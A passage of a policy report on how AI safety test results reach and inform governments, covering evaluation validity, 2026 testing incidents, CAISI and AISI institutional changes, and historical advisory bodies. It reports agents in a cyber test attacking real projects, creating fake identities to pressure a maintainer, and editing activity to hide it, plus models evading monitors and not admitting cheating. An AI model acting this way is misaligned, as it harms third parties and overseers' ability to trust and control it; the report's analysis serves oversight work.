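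Three of the researchers separately rated each study on construct validity, external validity and content validity, which is how fully a test covers the property. They graded each kind of validity as reasonable, needing caution or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" grade made a study's evidence "speculative". Mostly cautionary grades made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the evidence was for or against it, and mostly "reasonable" grades made it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments. The researchers then combined the studies of each property.

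| Property | Meaning | Assessments | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to reach a goal | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Agency | Planning and acting independently | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
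| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a badly designed training reward | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |

No study got a "reasonable" grade for external validity. For example, one experiment on self-preservation put 16 models in invented crises where a harmful act was the only way to protect their goals, so a model might have been playing a role or solving a puzzle. More realistic experiments can be too dangerous to run, since nobody could responsibly release a model on the internet to see whether it spreads. Uuk and colleagues therefore think strong external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties.

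"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk. The grades are also limited because the researchers had no independent standard for validating their rules for combining scores, and because they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. Several of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, although they did not give the evidence high marks. The bigger problem is that the studies only tested models available up to mid-2025, and the one negative grade already looks doubtful. In April 2026 AISI reported on an agent it had placed in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

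Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to demand the same quality of evidence for every kind of risk, because some are inherently harder to study. They are right that a fixed standard would favour the risks that are easiest to test. But if a lack of evidence never counted against a claim, regulators could justify almost any restriction. Here too, the evidence required can depend on how burdensome the action is. Weak evidence can justify mandatory incident reports and more realistic tests, but a ban on a useful product needs stronger evidence, much as drug regulators expect better evidence for some decisions than for others.

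The review also supports some older advice in detail. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned against basing policy on evaluations alone, and UK AISI said its tests were not certificates of safety. A regulator can reasonably treat a failed safety test as a reason to act, but it has to read a pass alongside incident reports, the developer's security and evidence from actual use.

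### When tests reached the real world

In the summer of 2026, an AISI test accidentally produced the kind of real-world evidence that the review found lacking. The institute gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, across 122 runs. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and shut down all the runs within an hour.

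AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, listed 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it said that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

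Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, so the incident shows that a model can do this unprompted while pursuing a task, but not how often it would in ordinary use. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although other agents misbehaved even with proper instructions. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

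Incident rates also need careful interpretation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the count for Mythos 5 as nine of 43 runs, or 21%. A standard formula puts the underlying rate between 11% and 35%, but it assumes that the runs were independent. They were not, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI has since built a simulation of this kind of attack to measure the behaviour without endangering anyone. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

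The summer's incidents also interrupted testing. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet. It also paused some training environments while it added live monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). After a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI halted research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

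AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations. It had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring, and revised how it designs tests. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including some in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the summer's incidents, but it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

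These precautions were sensible, but they make the results harder to rely on. Real attackers have internet access, so a model tested without it may look weaker than it is. If a new model scores lower than one that AISI tested in June, the difference may come from the network controls, and an official should ask the testers to run the older model again under the new conditions. Because of the pause, a model released in August or September would also have missed AISI's riskiest cyber tests, so the absence of a warning from the institute would not have been evidence that the model was safe.

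### Reassuring results from models that are hard to monitor

AISI's new precautions depend partly on monitoring, which is becoming harder. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor is often a second AI model that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how this kind of oversight could weaken. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

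Testers use monitors to measure behaviour as well as to stop it. AISI used one to count cheating attempts and described its figures as lower bounds because the monitor could miss some. If monitors start to miss more, the count will fall even if the models behave no better. Asking the models about their behaviour is not a good substitute, because in the cheating study they did not reliably admit to cheating and said it was wrong less than half the time.

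A test that misses more dangerous models can reverse a decision. In the earlier worked example, restricting a model was the better choice if the chance that it was dangerous exceeded 6%. Suppose officials initially put that chance at 20% and use the example's test, which flags 80% of dangerous models. A clean result lowers the chance to about 5%, so they should allow the release. If the model is harder to monitor and the test flags only 60% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 10%, so they should restrict it.

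An official given a result showing no bad behaviour should ask how many known cases the monitor caught in testing. AISI checked this in its cheating study, using examples that staff had identified by hand. The check matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave, because success in a capability test is usually obvious. Even there, a model could still mislead testers by deliberately underperforming.

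### A template for reporting a finding

A finding written for a decision-maker can fit on one page. The example below uses AISI's July incident. Testers should fill in the last two rows before they run a planned test, when they don't yet have a result to defend.

| Item | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence on what the model can or tends to do, and under what conditions | With its filters off and the internet on, Mythos 5 sometimes targets real people and organisations, unprompted, to finish a hacking task |
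| Test | The model version, tools, safeguards, budget and number of runs, with any faults | 43 runs of a simulated hacking challenge in July 2026, some with a faulty prompt |
| Comparison | Results for other models, or for people with ordinary tools | One of 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of 44 runs for five other models |
| Uncertainty | The likely range, and what the testers could not establish | Nine of 43 runs, which were not independent. Unclear when the agents knew that their targets were real |
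| What would overturn it | A result that would make the testers withdraw or weaken the claim | Strong evidence that the agents took their targets to be part of the simulation |
| Decisions it bears on | The choices it could change, and any it should not | Whether to require network controls and live monitoring during tests. Little bearing on public models with their filters on |

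## Getting the result to those with power to act

A finding can change a decision only if it reaches an official who can act on it in time. In the worked example, the test was worth about £16 million per model because the authority saw the result before deciding on release. If there were an even chance that the result would arrive too late, the test would be worth only about £8 million.

### How results reach an authority

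There are six main channels.

| Channel | What it depends on | Who controls the timing | Who can check the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access agreement | The developer's willingness, and sometimes its government's | The developer | Government testers, who run the model themselves |
| Duty to report | A clear definition of what to report, and a penalty for silence | Legislators or officials set a deadline, which may start only when the company notices the problem | The authority, if it can demand records |
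| Publication | The testers' freedom to publish | The publisher | Anyone with enough detail and access to the model |
| Classified briefing | Security clearances | The agency that holds the result | Other cleared officials |
| Whistleblowing | An employee who will take the risk | The employee | Anyone who can get documents or question the employer |
| Direct contact between executives and officials | Personal relations | The executive | Often nobody, until the official calls in testers |

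Governments get most of their own results on unreleased models through access agreements. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements provide for tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). An executive order in June called for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government a model up to 30 days before wider release. The limit in an earlier draft was reportedly 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Testers who have the model can check for themselves what it can do, but the developer can hand it over late, or not at all, without breaking any law.

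A duty to report is meant to remove a company's choice about whether to disclose. Some US states and the EU impose such duties by statute, and an EU panel of scientists can also send alerts to regulators. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the US federal government announced its own duty on 9 October 2026. A White House task force told AI companies that they must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had informed the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The task force specified no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Reporting also depends on the company noticing the incident, and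 the State Department heard about the first application roughly five months after the model sent it.

Classified briefings let officials hear technical details that would be unsafe to publish. The June order told three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office. But very few people can catch a mistake in a classified finding, and a developer may even have to respond to one that it isn't allowed to read.

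Whistleblowers can reveal results that their employers would prefer to keep private. They often act only after other channels have failed, so the information may come late, and one employee may know only some of the facts. Leaks to the press have similar weaknesses, but they can be the only source available. Much of what the public knows about CAISI's troubles in 2026 came from unnamed current and former officials.

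Direct contact is probably the fastest channel. Amazon's chief executive took his researchers' concerns about Anthropic's model directly to the Treasury Secretary, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. An official can act on such a conversation the same day, but the finding comes from someone with commercial interests, and perhaps without a test report. The response can also depend on how well the people involved get on. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed the loss of access to Anthropic's models partly to personality clashes, and its unnamed sources disagreed even about the company's first response. One familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the problem as not real, while another close to Anthropic said the company had never refused to resolve it. A written finding with a dated reply would have left much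 less room for that disagreement.

### What happened to CAISI in 2026

Much of the AI industry thinks CAISI should be the government's natural point of contact, according to Gold in the August 2026 CNN report *It feels like early COVID*. By then the White House had spent several months limiting what the centre could do.

The centre first lost its leaders. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards that company. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask for an explanation. He described Fall's departure as a resignation in one paragraph and an ousting in another. NIST's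 director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting director, and it still had no permanent director in November.

A few days after CAISI announced its three new agreements on 5 May, it deleted the announcement from its website. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the text would conflict with the coming executive order. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings between agencies.

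In June, about a week after President Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed while the government put the order into effect. CAISI could continue testing and working with other agencies. The instruction came amid concern about people using advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story.

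The pause had at least one exception, the joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that CAISI and AISI published on 23 July. But Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study the subject and publish "as appropriate".

Money was short throughout. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times as much. Its CAISI figure is higher because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both comparisons imply a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million for the British institute. CAISI has about 30 staff, and AISI has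 around three times as many.

CAISI had little say in the year's most prominent decision. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls took it offline, but Transformer found little sign that their results influenced the decision. No one in the federal government or at the AI companies was legally required to consider their findings.

The centre took its new name, CAISSI, in the autumn. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited the two men to co-manage the centre. On 8 November, the Associated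 Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials, who remained anonymous to protect current staff.

### Lost independence or gained influence

Critics of the new arrangement told the Associated Press they feared that officials would alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but the critics have good reason to worry. The White House had already removed a director and stopped most public reports, and Cairncross, who helped order that stop, would now supervise some of the staff. An informal reporting line also makes interference harder to detect, because there may be no record of who asked for a change.

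Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Events in June also support this argument. The centre was then formally further from the White House and had very little influence, and its staff couldn't explain a test result at a meeting because they weren't allowed to attend.

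Both readings could be right, since testers can be heard in private while losing the freedom to contradict their superiors in public. But closeness to power doesn't have to end that freedom. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the British prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. It still publishes many of its results, including a frank account of its own accident in July. Transformer points out that the developers' published documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, although CAISI may have passed some on privately.

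The National Research Council's 1983 committee, which preferred to keep assessors inside the agencies they served, would probably have objected more to the secrecy than to the move. The best sign that the centre had kept its independence would be a dated, written assessment that the White House disliked but left unchanged. Congress could also make the centre harder to sideline by passing the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee marked up in June. The act would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million a year.

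### The dispute over AISI's access

AISI can publish, but most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. It was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release tests, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the change caused concern in the British government and at AISI (cited in Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

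The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, earlier reviews had still left AISI time to test Anthropic's models before release.

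Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It withheld Mythos 5.1 and said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September, was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted. OpenAI, which launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day, declined to comment on the request, and it is unclear whether AISI saw those two models before launch.

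The American argument has some merit. A new model may be able to find flaws in government systems, and every extra organisation that holds it is another place it could leak from. But if the testing is done in sequence and American agencies use all 30 days allowed under the June order, AISI would have no time left to test before the release. The United States would also lose an early second opinion from a team much larger than its own.

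On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access and said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone reliant on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

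American developers can therefore give AISI their models before release again, but they don't have to, and the US government could repeat its request. The interruption lasted about six weeks from the launch of Mythos 5.1. For the first month, AISI had also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations.

### Publishing results or keeping them secret

Publishing a finding can bring it to people the testers would not have thought to tell. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a system it was testing had escaped and hacked into another company. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found the three incidents described earlier. Until then neither Anthropic nor the companies its models had broken into knew about them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If OpenAI had told only the government, officials could have asked other developers to check their records, but only if someone had thought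 of it.

Outsiders can also find mistakes in a published test, such as a high score that a model got by cheating. Senator Budd, a Republican, urged the White House to let CAISI publish again. He argued that open findings help other researchers improve their tests, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe products. Publication also makes it harder for officials to ignore a result, because legislators can ask why nothing happened.

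However, a full report may contain a working jailbreak or a new method of attack, and it can show thieves which model is most worth stealing. Some tests also involve secrets. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that it is difficult for anyone but the government to measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Even without details, a statement that a model can do something dangerous may encourage people to try it. Developers who expect bad publicity may also share less under a voluntary agreement.

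Most of these dangers come from the details, which testers can leave out. The Kimi K3 assessment is a good example. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. It never achieved the most severe kind of software exploit in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 of 41 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The report does not name the strongest American models it compares Kimi K3 with. These results help a company judge how much to improve its defences without giving attackers instructions.

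The two governments published their finding only four days before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, and attackers can learn from it that the model will help them. If that was acceptable, it is hard to see why the danger of misuse would justify withholding every summary about an American model. The American models are more capable, which is a good reason to leave out more detail but not to withhold the summaries entirely.

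Testers can reveal even less by publishing only trends. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. A legislator can use these figures to judge how soon a rule might become outdated, but they won't help an official decide what to do about a particular model.

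When the details matter, outside experts with security clearances could read the full report and state publicly whether the summary is fair. The NSA director's power to share assessments with researchers might allow this. However, reviewers chosen by the agency would reassure few people, so it would be better for a legislature or an independent inspector to choose them. Clearances and handling rules would also slow the work. Some of CNN's sources worried that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate testing in general.

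Delaying publication may be enough for a jailbreak or a software flaw. Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish the details once it has a fix or a deadline has passed. AI testers could publish a short summary at once and the technique later. A deadline matters because officials can easily let a temporary restriction continue. CAISI's reports were supposed to stop only while the government implemented the June order, but five months later the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The administration had also planned to keep its framework for testing frontier models unpublished, and the companies it consulted were relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

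## Turning results into advice: technology assessment offices and chief scientific advisers

An official who gets a result in time may still not know what to do about it. The joint test of Kimi K3, for instance, measured how far the model got in a simulated attack on a company network, but a minister can't tell from the result whether to warn hospitals, pay for better defences or do nothing.

Legislatures and governments needed to turn technical results into advice on other technologies long before AI. Some legislatures set up a technology assessment office, which studies a technology's effects and the policy options. Some governments appointed a chief scientific adviser, a senior official who brings scientific evidence to ministers or the head of government. Both arrangements have long records, including some failures that public inquiries have examined in detail.

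### The US Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Members of Congress had to vote on costly technical projects such as a supersonic airliner, and most of the people who could explain those projects worked for the executive branch, which was asking for the money. The office opened in 1974 and produced about 750 studies on subjects including acid rain, health care and climate change before it closed in 1995. By then it had a budget of $21.9 million and could employ up to 143 full-time staff, plus contractors for particular projects.

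The chair of any congressional committee could request an OTA study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. OTA's board and director could also start one. Because most requests came from committees, a study usually had at least a few readers who had to decide on a bill or a budget.

The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, so the party that controlled Congress could not outvote the other. Its approval was needed to start each major study and to release the report, but releasing a report did not mean endorsing it.

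For each large study, the staff recruited an advisory panel of up to about 20 outsiders, including academic experts and people from the affected industries and campaign groups. The panel criticised the plan and the drafts but did not write the report, and its members did not have to agree with each other or with the result. Members of National Research Council committees, by contrast, sign a joint text and usually have to settle on wording they can all accept.

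The Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) reports set out policy options and the likely consequences of each, and left the choice to Congress. In the terms of the 1983 Red Book, the staff did the risk assessment and prepared options for risk management.

### A study that changed a decision and one that did not

In March 1983 President Reagan signed a directive that let federal agencies require employees to take polygraph tests during leak investigations. The Defense Department also wanted to use polygraphs more widely to screen staff. A House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to review the science. In *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), OTA found some evidence that polygraphs worked in investigations of particular crimes, but very little that they worked for screening.

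The staff also explained that screening is harder because, when very few of the people tested are guilty, most of those who fail are innocent. Suppose 1,000 employees, one of them a spy, took a polygraph as accurate as the test in the earlier worked example. About 100 innocent employees would fail, and the spy would still have a one-in-five chance of passing.

The White House suspended the directive's polygraph rules in early 1984. In 1988 Congress stopped most private employers from using lie detectors to screen job applicants. OTA doesn't deserve all the credit, since trade unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned for the law, and Congress exempted government employers, whose plans had prompted the study. But OTA had answered a question that Congress was about to decide, and had clearly found one use of the polygraph to be worse than another.

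OTA had much less effect on Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space. In 1984 it published *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, a background paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to guide policy. The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused. Congress gave the programme about $1.4 billion for 1985 and roughly twice that for 1986, though less than Reagan had requested.

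Carter had tested Reagan's public claim that the system could protect the whole population. Many members of Congress supported the programme for other reasons, such as partial protection for missile bases or a stronger negotiating position with the Soviet Union. The paper was of almost no use to them in deciding how to vote, because they would have voted the same way whether or not a perfect defence was possible. A study of how well a partial defence would work, and what it would cost, would have been more likely to change their votes.

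### Why Congress closed the office, and what replaced it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut government, and they began with Congress's own budget. Since at least 1980, critics had called OTA unnecessary because it duplicated work done elsewhere. Some Republicans also thought it was biased against them, and the missile defence paper had strengthened that view. Large studies often took more than a year, so some arrived after the vote they might have informed. Congress ended OTA's funding in 1995. The Republican representative Amo Houghton objected that his colleagues were cutting off "unbiased knowledge about science and technology".

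The balanced board kept either party from controlling individual studies, but a new majority that saw little use for the office could still end its funding. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could revive OTA just by funding it again, as several politicians have proposed.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has taken over part of OTA's work. It began with a small pilot in 2002. In January 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff, which has since grown to more than 100. Like OTA, the team offers policy options, which keeps it out of political choices. GAO's ordinary audits make recommendations to agencies, and the head of an agency then has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what it has done or plans to do. That requirement doesn't apply to policy options, so the team has no procedure for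 making an agency respond.

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, is a smaller operation. It mostly writes short briefings of about four pages for MPs and peers. Outside experts review the briefings before publication, and a board of parliamentarians and scientists oversees the office's work. The office makes no recommendations, and ministers don't have to reply. A briefing is less thorough than an OTA study was, but it takes far less time and money, which may be one reason the British office has survived.

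### Chief scientific advisers and SAGE

An adviser inside government can speak to a minister on the day of a decision. The UK has had a chief scientific adviser since 1964. Angela McLean, who has held the post since 2023, advises the prime minister and the cabinet and leads the Government Office for Science, which has about 150 staff. Most departments also have their own chief scientific adviser. None of these advisers can overrule a minister. Much of their advice is private, so outsiders often can't tell whether a minister followed it.

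In an emergency, the government can call on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or SAGE. The chief scientific adviser chairs it, jointly with the chief medical officer in a health emergency, and invites different experts each time to suit the problem. SAGE gives ministers an agreed account of the evidence, including how confident its members are, through COBR, the government's crisis committee. Before Covid, the government had used SAGE for swine flu, volcanic ash and the Fukushima nuclear accident, so ministers could also call it for a large cyberattack by AI agents.

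In July 2026, the British government moved many of the people involved when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Three departments took over its duties, according to UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). The Government Office for Science is now part of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. That department funds and manages it, but McLean still reports on scientific matters to the prime minister and the cabinet secretary, the most senior civil servant.

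The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the testers at AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy, and that a new AI Taskforce would sit at the centre of government. Patrick Vallance chairs the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (2026). He was chief scientific adviser during the Covid pandemic and had resigned as science minister a week earlier, as Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance quits as science minister* (2026) reported. The American testers have also moved closer to the head of government, since CAISSI's staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

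In the Cabinet Office, AISI may well get a minister's attention more easily, but Parliament will find it harder to follow what happens next. In September, Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that the House of Commons science committee would formally cover only the Government Office for Science, so the MPs who oversee the advisers have no formal responsibility for AISI. Burnham had also abolished the cabinet committee that dealt with science, and none of the seven that remain has a specific brief for science or technology. A finding that concerns several departments therefore has no obvious group of ministers to consider it, unless the taskforce or the National Security Council takes it up.

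### How cautious advice on BSE became reassurance

In 1986, British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. The government asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, to advise. In February 1989 they reported that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. They reasoned mainly from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, which people had been exposed to for some two centuries without apparent harm. In the next sentence they warned that if they were wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

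Both statements were reasonable on the evidence of 1989. *The BSE Inquiry*, published in October 2000 by a public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips, described how ministers and officials cited the scientists' report for years as if it had shown that beef was safe. The scientists' opinion was provisional, and those who cited it usually left out the warning.

The report also mixed scientific judgement with judgement about precautions. Southwood's group advised manufacturers to keep certain cattle organs out of baby food but gave no such advice for other food, and it did not clearly explain why. A reader could easily conclude that the group had found the organs safe for adults, when it had decided that the risk to adults did not justify the trouble of a ban. The government had difficulty defending the different treatment of baby food and banned the organs from all human food in November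 1989. Some officials enforced the ban less strictly than they should have because they had heard that the risk to people was remote.

New evidence did not change the public message much either. In May 1990 scientists announced that a domestic cat had died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE could cross between species more easily than scrapie. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people after all. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in the UK.

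Phillips did not find that the government had lied. Officials believed the risk was remote and worried that an honest account of the uncertainty would cause panic. He thought the campaign of reassurance was a mistake because people felt betrayed in 1996 and then distrusted what the government told them about other risks. He wanted advisers to publish their reasoning and their doubts. When a choice involved more than science, he wanted them to set out the options and leave the decision to ministers.

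AI results can be treated the same way. When AISI writes that a model showed no sign of a dangerous behaviour in a given test, a press office can shorten this to "AISI found the model safe" without inventing anything. The one-page reporting template makes this harder, because writers using it put the conditions in the same sentence as the claim and name the evidence that would overturn it. If Southwood's group had named infection in another species as such evidence, ministers would have had to ask for new advice when the cat died, or explain why they didn't need it.

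### What the Covid inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, has examined how the same system worked under much greater pressure. Its first report, in July 2024, found that before the pandemic ministers had not heard a broad enough range of scientific opinion, and advisers had too little freedom to disagree with the prevailing view. As a result, the country had planned mainly for influenza. Hallett recommended that "red teams" of outsiders regularly challenge the evidence and the plans.

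The second report, in November 2025, dealt with the decisions themselves. Hallett thought SAGE had given high-quality advice at great speed, but ministers had not told it clearly what they wanted to achieve, which limited what the scientists could offer. An adviser can estimate how many people will die under each of three policies, but cannot say which policy fits the government's aims without knowing how ministers weigh those deaths against closed schools and lost jobs. Ministers still told the public that they were following the science, which made it sound as if the scientists had chosen the policies.

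Hallett summarised the government's response as "too little, too late". England went into lockdown on 23 March 2020. The inquiry cited modelling which suggested that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by about 23,000. The exact figure depends heavily on the model, but a week mattered a great deal because infections were doubling every few days.

The advisers bore some of the blame for the delay in March. Part of the case for waiting was a belief that people would tire of restrictions, but Hallett found that this "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioural science. By the autumn the advice was much clearer. On 21 September SAGE listed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown among measures for urgent consideration. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, chose milder restrictions, and England went into a second national lockdown on 5 November. Johnson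 had the advice, the power and the time to act in September, so the decision was his responsibility.

The Treasury did not consult the scientists when it designed its summer scheme to subsidise restaurant meals, which shows that even an adviser with direct access to the prime minister cannot influence a decision they are not told about.

### Two frameworks, tested on these cases

In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues used case studies of environmental advice to develop a general account of when advice works. They argued that people are more likely to act on scientific information if they see it as relevant to their decision (their term is "salient"), credible as science, and legitimate, meaning that its producers were unbiased and treated opposing views and interests fairly. Improving one of these qualities often damages another. For instance,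 including industry representatives may make a study more legitimate to companies but less credible to scientists.

The table applies the three conditions to four pieces of advice, as the people receiving it probably saw it at the time.

| Advice | Relevant? | Credible? | Legitimate? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA on polygraphs, 1983 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Helped to change policy |
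| OTA on missile defence, 1984 | Only to people who expected a perfect defence | Yes, though the Defense Department disputed it | Not to the programme's supporters | Funding rose |
| Southwood on BSE, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ministers relied on it too heavily |
| SAGE on a circuit breaker, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | The prime minister rejected it |

Cash and colleagues' conditions explain the two American cases quite well but the British ones badly. Southwood's advice met all three and contributed to a disaster, because people believed a simplified version of it. SAGE's advice in September 2020 came close to meeting all three, but Johnson weighed the costs differently. The conditions describe what makes people accept information, but they don't cover whether people understand it correctly or are willing to accept the consequences of acting on it.

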